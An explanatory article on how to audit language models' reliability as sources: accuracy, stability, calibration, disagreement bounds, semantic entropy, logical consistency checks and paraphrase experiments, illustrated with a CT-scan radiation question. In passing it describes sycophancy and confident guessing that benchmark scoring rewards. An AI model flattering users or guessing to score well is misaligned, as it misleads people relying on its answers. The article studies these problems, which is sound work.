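# How reliable language models are as sources on complex and contested subjects, and how to audit them

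## What it takes for a language model to be a reliable source

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. People use chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to look up facts, get subjects explained and find out what specialists think. A chatbot's reliability as a source depends on whether its answers are correct, whether they stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, and whether they represent disagreement among specialists fairly. Computer scientists, journalists and specialists in many fields now test these things. Philosophers have been writing for much longer about when a person should believe what others tell them.

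Specialists disagree about whether a small dose of radiation, such as a patient receives from a CT scan, raises the risk of cancer. Regulators generally assume that it does, in proportion to the dose and with no safe threshold. They extrapolate largely from people who received higher doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At low doses, any effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary rate of cancer, and some radiation biologists argue that cells repair the damage and that the risk is not proportional to the dose. A chatbot can write three tidy paragraphs saying that every dose adds risk, or three saying that nobody has shown harm at the dose of a single scan. A patient who reads only one of these answers will find little in the prose to help judge whether it is reliable.

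A human author's command of technical vocabulary is at least weak evidence of years spent in a field, because it is hard to fake. A language model writes with the same polish on every subject, whether or not the content is right. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge.

Many people are in that patient's position. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. It also found that 42% use them to search for information, 20% use them to get medical advice, and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, found that the share of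 people using AI every week to get information rose from 11% to 24% in a year. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, only a third said they always or often click through to the sources.

The companies' own user counts are larger but less precise. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and the company has since reported 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. An OpenAI and Harvard analysis of about 1.1 million conversations, summarized in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, found that information-seeking rose from 14% of ChatGPT use in mid-2024 to 24% by mid-2025.

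### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers begin with an enormous body of text, much of it extracted from the web (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*). They adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next token, a word or part of a word, as well as possible. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Even at this stage, two people asking about the same subject can get different answers. One may be using a model whose training text ends a year earlier, or they may word the question differently. "Are CT scans dangerous?" resembles the text of patient forums, while "What is the evidence for the linear no-threshold model?" resembles the text of journals, so the likely continuations differ.

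Developers then train the model on human preferences. Raters compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters tend to reward clarity and a helpful tone, but they often cannot check the content of a technical answer, so a persuasive answer may beat a correct one. This training is also one suspected cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A patient who mentions being frightened of radiation may therefore get a different answer from one who mentions finding such fears absurd.

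The company that runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. It may set the tone and length of answers, restrict some topics, and supply the date or notes from the user's earlier conversations. The same model can answer differently in a hospital's app and in a general chatbot, or for two people with different histories in the same chatbot.

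Even with all of this identical, chance plays a part. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the answer to the CT question opens with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3. Of a hundred people who type the same words, about thirty will get an answer that opens with "No", and the rest of the answer will tend to agree with that opening, because each token depends on those before it. At a temperature of 0.5, the split is about 84 to 16. Near zero, almost everyone gets "Yes". The model's underlying probability of "No" is still 0.3, but users no longer have any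 way to notice it. Many current models also generate long working before the visible answer, and a different draw early in the working can lead to a different conclusion.

Many chatbots also retrieve documents, from the web or a fixed collection, and draw on them in their answers. What they retrieve varies a good deal. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to six commercial chatbots (*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI, 2026). Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Suzgun and Zou attribute the difference as much to publishers' restrictions and licensing as to the quality of the search. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%.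 Its answer differed from the BBC's because it retrieved a different page, not because it misread one.

### Accuracy, stability, calibration, coverage and balance

Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within answers, that are correct. An answer with nine true background claims and a false conclusion scores 90% when graded by claim and zero when graded as a whole.

Stability is the degree to which a model gives the same answer in substance when the question keeps its meaning but the wording, run or setting changes. Testers often measure it with a paraphrase set, a group of differently worded questions that ask for the same information. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 100 questions ten times. The first gets 90 questions right every time and the other ten wrong every time. The second has a 90% chance of being right on each try at every question. Both are 90%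 accurate, but the second gets nearly all the questions right at least once and only about 35 of them right all ten times (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). The difference between those two shares, about 65 percentage points, is its reliability gap. The first model's gap is zero, and it is the better source on the 90 questions it gets right, but on the other ten, repeating the question gives the user no sign that the answer is wrong.

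A model is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. If it says it is "90% sure" of each of a thousand answers, about 900 should be correct. A model that put 50% on every yes-or-no question and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A model that is right 80% of the time but always sounds certain is more dangerous to readers who don't know the subject, because they can't tell which fifth of its answers to doubt.

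A specialist would expect an answer to contain certain facts or positions, and coverage is the share of these that it contains. Balance means giving each position on a contested question the weight that its evidence and expert support warrant. An answer on CT scans that correctly explains only the regulators' assumption is accurate but has poor coverage. If it also describes every dissenting theory, with a paragraph of equal length for each, its coverage is excellent but it is poorly balanced.

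One model can be better than another at one skill and worse at a closely related one. Stanford HAI tested models on questions that contained a false assumption. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false assumptions but got only 55% of the final answers right. Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right, because its search often turned up the correct facts. A single score for handling such questions would hide that Gemini's users are more likely to get a wrong answer, while Grok's are more likely not to be told that their question rests on a false assumption.

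### Settled, contested and unknown questions

What counts as a good answer depends on the state of knowledge. A question is settled when the relevant specialists give the same answer to it. For example, a whole-body dose of several sieverts, received all at once, endangers life. A good answer says so plainly, and adding "some experts disagree" would make it worse.

When informed specialists disagree on a question, a good answer reports who holds each position, on what evidence, and which is the majority view, if there is one. It may favor one side if the reader can see that it does. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) separates the primary questions of a field, such as whether low doses cause cancer, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and how prominent researchers assess it. A grader who cannot know the answer to a primary question can still check an answer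 to a secondary one. In Goldman's terms, a model that answered secondary questions well would be an expert in a weak sense, meaning that it would be well informed about the debate whether or not it was right about the primary question.

Other questions have no known answer. For example, doctors can estimate the probability that a particular scan caused a patient's tumor, but they generally have no test that would settle the individual case. The model should abstain on such questions, either by declining to answer or by making clear that the answer is not known, and ideally it should give the nearest thing that is known. A confident yes or no would be a failure even if it happened to be true.

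Sorting questions into these kinds takes judgment, and counting the people on each side is not enough. Goldman points out that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would still not have good reason to favor the creationists. The sorting also goes out of date, because a question may be open when the training text ends and settled by the time someone asks it.

### Informants, instruments and the novice's problem

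An informant, in a broad sense, is a person or system that others rely on to tell them what is true. The philosophical use of the word comes from Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), which starts from people's need to choose someone to ask about things they cannot see for themselves. If a tiger may be approaching, for example, it is better to ask someone up a tree than someone in a cave. For Craig, a good informant is within reach, open to being asked, likely enough to be right for the purpose at hand, and recognizable as likely to be right. Craig calls the signs that make an informant recognizable, such as being up the tree, indicator properties. Chatbots easily meet the first two conditions. How likely they are to be right varies by subject, and much of the difficulty lies in recognizing when they are likely to be right, because fluency, the sign readers notice first,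 is present in both good and bad answers.

Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes the philosopher Miranda Fricker's version, in which informants are "epistemic agents who convey information" and sources of information are states of affairs from which an inquirer can learn something. A forester who gives a tree's age is an informant, while the rings in the stump are a source of information. Is a chatbot an informant or a source of information?

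*Communications of the ACM* explains that philosophers call any act of telling, spoken or written, testimony. They disagree about whether a language model can give it. *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that ordinary use of chatbots works like testimony, since people argue with them, get annoyed when they are evasive and cite them in discussions, and companies build them to apologize and correct themselves. This is decent evidence about users, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbots are testifying. The standard objection is that asserting something requires intention, and perhaps belief, and that a language model may have neither. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a reply an enthusiast could give. Even if the output is only "quasi-assertion", the speaker's state of mind may make no difference to how a hearer gets knowledge from the words, just as an airport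 announcement is no less useful when a computer makes it.

Some positions fall in between. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, but allows that it may sometimes be better to trust a chatbot's output than a person's testimony. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject both fictionalism and the idea that a chatbot asserts by proxy. They look at how assertion develops and propose calling what chatbots do "proto-assertion." Heersmink and colleagues regard language models as cognitive artifacts, or tools for thinking.

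Whether chatbots testify or are instruments affects when a user may believe them. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may accept what someone tells them unless there is a stronger reason not to. That might apply to chatbots if they testify, but if they are instruments, a user needs evidence that they work, as with a thermometer. Even if they testify, the user can lose the reason to believe them. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener opens their eyes, sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, and no longer has reason to believe the descriptions. A rule that favors believing both sources also doesn't help when they contradict each other. On either view, a person with two conflicting answers about CT scans needs evidence about the sources.

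Goldman's paper is about where a novice could, without becoming an expert, get such evidence when two experts disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for dropping this problem, though it agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves. Goldman is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence, all of which change when the expert is a chatbot.

A novice choosing between experts can first look at their arguments. The novice usually cannot check the premises, but may notice that one side keeps rebutting the other without being rebutted in turn. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Chatbots always reply this way, and can do so for either side.

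A second kind of evidence that a source is reliable is appraisal by other experts, including formal credentials. Exam scores are a weaker credential for a model than for a medical student, who has usually also spent years on hospital wards. Some people now ask chatbots to appraise sources. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 33% of those who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source is.

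A source's financial interests can also make it less reliable. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Chatbot companies have financial interests too. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's advertising business has reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. This is a reason to check answers about products, though it isn't evidence that ads have distorted any.

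Goldman thinks that past track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. A novice cannot judge an expert's past answers directly, but Goldman points out that some claims become checkable later. In 2000, only an astronomer could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Track records are less useful for chatbots, because companies replace models every few months and the record may belong to a system no longer in use. The questions users can check, such as sports results or museum opening hours, are also seldom like the ones they need help with. An audit would provide a better record. It is a planned, repeatable test against criteria fixed beforehand, run by a party able to report the result.

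The remaining kind of evidence is agreement, which is the easiest kind to get with chatbots. The patient can ask the CT question again, or put it to three other chatbots, in a couple of minutes. Goldman cautions that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would repeat it whether it was true or false. *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes this principle. Four chatbots trained on much of the same web text may be more like those followers than like four independent doctors.

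## What agreement among answers can and cannot prove

A patient who puts the CT question to several chatbots can conclude more from a contradiction than from a match. If two answers contradict each other, the patient knows that at least one is wrong, though not which one, whereas two matching answers may both be right or may share the same mistake.

### The disagreement bound

Suppose an auditor has a list of questions, each with exactly one correct answer, and puts every question to a model in two wordings. Let *d* be the share of questions on which the two answers are incompatible. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the model's error rates under the two wordings, which the auditor does not know. Every incompatible pair contains at least one error, so

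*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*, and therefore (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2 ≥ *d* / 2

If an auditor collects two answers to each of 100 questions and 20 of the pairs are incompatible, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the average error rate is at least 10%. The auditor doesn't need an answer key, only the ability to tell when two answers cannot both be true.

The real error rate may be much higher. Let *b* be the share of questions that get two incompatible wrong answers, and *s* the share that get two matching wrong answers. The average error rate is then *d*/2 + *b*/2 + *s*, but without an answer key the auditor can observe only *d*, the share of questions that get two incompatible answers.

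Asking a question more times can raise the minimum share of answers that must be wrong, because at most one of several mutually incompatible answers is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A reader who doesn't know the birthday can still conclude that at least two of those dates are wrong. All three are, since the birthday is in the autumn. More generally, if the answers fall into mutually incompatible groups and the largest group holds a share *m* of them, at least 1 − *m* of the answers are wrong.

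The bound fails if the auditor counts two answers as disagreeing when neither is wrong. A model that answers one wording correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other has made no error, so *d* should include only pairs in which both replies give a substantive answer. Questions with several acceptable answers cause a similar problem. Asked to name a risk of a CT scan, a model may say "radiation" once and "a reaction to the contrast dye" the next time, and both are right.

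Two wordings of a question may also differ slightly in meaning. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make a general version of the argument that contradiction implies error. They checked their paraphrases by hand but warn that some could still plausibly describe different events. The proof therefore depends on how closely the paraphrases match in meaning, and a *d* measured on a small sample of questions is itself uncertain. How often real models contradict themselves has to be measured by experiment.

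### Errors that repeat

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording has a *d* of zero and an error rate of 100%. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors of this kind in nine Qwen and Llama models. For each trivia or science question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from draw to draw, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, but if the pattern holds for current ones, repeating a question catches a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

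Putting the question to a different model helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Here the evidence is mixed. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are less encouraging. They consider two models that judge the same false claims and wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both accept is

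*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of claims and another on 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the first model makes every error the second makes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. With one way of reading the activations, that rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them; with another, it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Shared errors depended at least as much on each model's own error rate as on the correlation.

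The type of question probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always match, whereas a trivia question has many. For the same reason, two chatbots that answer "yes" to the CT question provide weaker evidence than two that independently arrive at the same unusual figure. If both found the figure on the same web page, though, they count as only one source.

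### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers by hand is slow, and a computer that compares them word by word will treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated way to compare answers by meaning. The method is meant to detect confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one random sample to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

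The method begins by asking the model the same question several times, usually ten, changing only the random seed. A program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. If the question is what the capital of France is, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. "15 June" and "some time in June" don't, because the first entails the second but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge entailment.

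The last step is to compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are over the groups:

*SE* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*. The full version calculates it from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. A simpler, discrete version counts the answers in each group, so it works even on a chatbot that outputs only text.

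Suppose seven of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names a different protein. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, which is about 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The entropy would be zero if all ten answers matched, and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten differed.

This score is not an error rate. The three groups are incompatible, so at least three of the ten answers must be wrong. If the answers had split five and five, at least five would be wrong, but the entropy would be lower, at 0.69, because there would be only two groups. An auditor who wants a guaranteed minimum number of wrong answers should therefore report the group sizes as well.

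Semantic entropy worked fairly well as a warning sign. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best of the older methods scored 0.698. To test longer texts, they broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled new answers to those questions.

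Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, and Tan and colleagues later tested this on four models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting errors that varied from answer to answer, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors the model repeated, which is no better than guessing. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

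The program can also group answers incorrectly. When one model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put these in separate groups and flagged a likely confabulation, though the answers were compatible. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that small changes to the model can substantially change the probabilities behind the full version. The original method also requires a lot of computation, so *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers an estimator that needs less.

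### Logical consistency checks

Answers to different questions can constrain each other, just as answers to paraphrases of one question do. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must sum to one. A forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2040 cannot be lower than the forecast for 2036. Fluri and colleagues describe the general method, in which an auditor picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

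The disagreement bound has a counterpart for probabilities. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to a claim and *q* to its negation, and the right probability for the claim is *t*. Then

|*p* − *t*| + |*q* − (1 − *t*)| ≥ |*p* + *q* − 1|

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. These sum to 1.2 instead of 1, so the two forecasts are off by at least 0.1 on average, whatever the true probability of Trump being elected is.

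In the 2023 tests by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation, which should add up to one, were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. On a harder check, which used Bayes' rule to relate conditional probabilities, violations exceeded the same threshold in 58.8% of cases. Instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first cut the negation failures to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A source can also be excellent overall and still be badly wrong in cases where a beginner could catch the error. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, and found that in rare positions its estimated chance of winning changed by as much as 69% when the board was rotated or mirrored, although this makes no difference to the game.

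Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent models also make better forecasts. They ran ten checks and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For instance, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. On two sets of questions, violations of a conditional-probability check correlated strongly with forecasting error (0.92 and 0.71). The simple negation check was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both consistency and forecasting. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions, which made it more consistent on the checks they had targeted but not reliably more accurate.

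A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both the negation check and the paraphrase check. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several successful attempts to train models to be more coherent. Such training may be worthwhile, but a high consistency score is weaker evidence of accuracy once developers have trained the model to be consistent.

Exact coherence is too strict a standard for language models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for every model and subject, conditional beliefs satisfied four coherence conditions exactly in at most 0.206% of cases. A test of coherence should therefore measure how large the violations are and whether they persist.

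*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether the answers of seven recent models are consistent with each other. In one type of problem, a model reads a news source's track record and judges whether a claim is true. In separate conversations, Potash asks for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, and puts the claim at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then give the claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it answers 0.80 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

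GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same, larger average gap, but when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM users much more than Gemini users.

Within every model, answers that were further from the model's other answers also tended to be further from the truth. But even GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its own other answers (0.34 against 0.08 on a log-odds scale).

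Gorbett and colleagues show which errors a logical check misses. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be proved without knowing which claim is true. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they also share an error, but the check can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11%. The proof also requires that exactly one claim in each pair is true. If an auditor mistakenly writes a pair in which both are true, accepting both is not an error.

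### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why models give confident wrong answers instead of abstaining. The first part concerns training on text. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one, they argue, because a model that writes has in effect to sort the true candidates from the false. They imagine using the model's probabilities to sort a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

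*error rate in writing* ≥ 2 × *error rate in sorting* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

The ratio |*V*| / |*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after this stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing other people's doesn't help the model tell a right date from a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

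Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

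Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 points from a guess under ordinary scoring. At a threshold of 0.75 it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and does better to abstain. *Nature* published a version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

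The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* replies that the idea of rewarded guessing is old, and that the new claim is that changes to training and scoring could fix it. Whether they could depends on what else rewards confidence, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. If so, developers could reform every benchmark and still train models to guess confidently when unsure.

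A more pessimistic reply is that false answers are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, answers that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never says anything false, but it can't help with most questions. Avoiding false answers this way is compatible with the proof, which only rules out answering everything correctly.

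The arithmetic of the scoring argument is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much current chatbots guess because of benchmark scoring. The 2025 paper argues from incentives and reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced guessing. The argument does help explain which errors can be caught by asking the same question several times. Guesses about facts that follow no pattern tend to vary, as the three birthdays did, while a misconception that is common in the training text can produce the same wrong answer every time.

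### Stability on a contested question

Neither semantic entropy nor the scoring rule was designed for questions on which specialists disagree. Farquhar and colleagues do not distinguish uncertainty caused by a lack of information from uncertainty in the underlying data. A model's answers about CT scans might vary because it has learned little about radiation or because it has learned both sides of the debate, and the entropy could be the same in both cases. Kalai and colleagues concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. A good account of a dispute is substantive but does not fit comfortably into any of them.

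Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence warrants giving 70% of the weight to the regulators' view of low-dose radiation and 30% to their critics' view. One chatbot presents only the regulators' view to every user. A second presents only the regulators' view to 70% of users and only the critics' view to the other 30%. A third explains both views to every user and weights them 70/30.

The second chatbot is balanced on average, but no user gets a balanced answer. The weight it gives the regulators' view is off by 0.3 for 70% of users and by 0.7 for the rest, for an average error of 0.42. The first chatbot is always off by 0.3, and the third has no error. The second would fail a test of stability, while the first and third would get the same perfect score. Asking again could at least reveal the dispute to users of the second chatbot, but not to users of the first.

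The third chatbot is the one to aim for. Its answers can vary in wording and examples, but they should consistently report which positions exist, who holds them, on what evidence, and how much support each has. Many of these are what Goldman calls secondary questions, which often have one correct answer even when the primary question is open. For example, "Do regulators generally assume that there is no safe threshold?" has one correct answer, so an auditor can apply the disagreement bound to it directly.

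The bound also applies to the weights. If two wordings lead a model to give the regulators' view weights of 0.8 and 0.5, those weights are off by at least 0.15 on average, whatever the right weight is. To find the right weight, however, the auditor needs specialists who can judge the evidence.

A test of contested questions should also include settled ones, to catch a model that reports a dispute every time. A chatbot that answered "experts disagree" to every question would be perfectly consistent. It would be right about the risks of low doses of radiation, but wrong about a whole-body dose of several sieverts, which is known to be life-threatening.

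## Experiments that reword or repeat the same question

Researchers can test how stable a model's answers are by rewording a question or repeating it word for word. Most use benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with known answers, so they can also see which answers are right.

### Early findings

The first results came from much weaker systems than today's. In 2019, Gan and Ng paraphrased questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and accuracy dropped substantially, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed that language models often answered paraphrased factual queries inconsistently. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, and accuracy shifted by up to 76 percentage points.

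Later studies were larger. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models on them (*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, 2025). Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A benchmark's original wording may therefore be good enough for comparing models but overstate how often they will be right when users word the questions differently. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes that preserved the meaning of the input lowered scores by up to about 21%.

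Much of the early evidence for large swings comes from a scoring method that users never encounter, so 76-point swings may not be typical of what users see. If they were, chatbots would be unusable as sources.

### How much of the instability comes from the scoring

Many multiple-choice tests use log-likelihood scoring. The tester looks at the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. This takes little compute, but an option can lose just because its wording is unusual.

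Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolated the effect of wording by training two small models on the same documents. For one model, they first translated the English text into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but not the facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models scored 72.3% and 70.0% under standard scoring. The researchers then wrote several paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and scored each option by its most probable version. The gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. The models tended to favor short, standard phrases, such as "Streak test" over "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were also sensitive to phrasing.

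This remedy gives a model credit for recognizing a fact in any form. It helps show what a model has learned, but it reveals little about whether the answer changes with the wording. That matters because a user normally types one wording and gets one answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that testers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 on a harder set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Using a model as judge also made the ranking of the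 four open models much more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

Their check with human graders is less reassuring. The graders marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. The share was 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 88% for SimpleQA, which asks for short, obscure facts. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates make little difference. That is true of average accuracy, since questions lost under one template are roughly offset by questions gained, but a user with one question faces a large chance, 27%, that the verdict depends on the template.

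Even the 88% is worse than it looks, because most of the stable verdicts were probably "wrong" all 12 times. GPT-4.1-mini wrote those answers, and it got only about 16% of the questions right when Faghih and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA.

### Forced choices

The form of a question can also change what a model appears to know. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They used six wordings for each pair and named the two items in both orders. Separately, they asked for the figures themselves, such as the length of each river.

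When asked which of two items was larger, the models often chose the one that was smaller according to their own figures, and the figures were right more often than the choices. The order of the items strongly affected the choice, and the smallest Qwen model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Models also tended to pick the more famous item. The largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, relied more on their figures, and models of all sizes did so when they wrote out their reasoning first.

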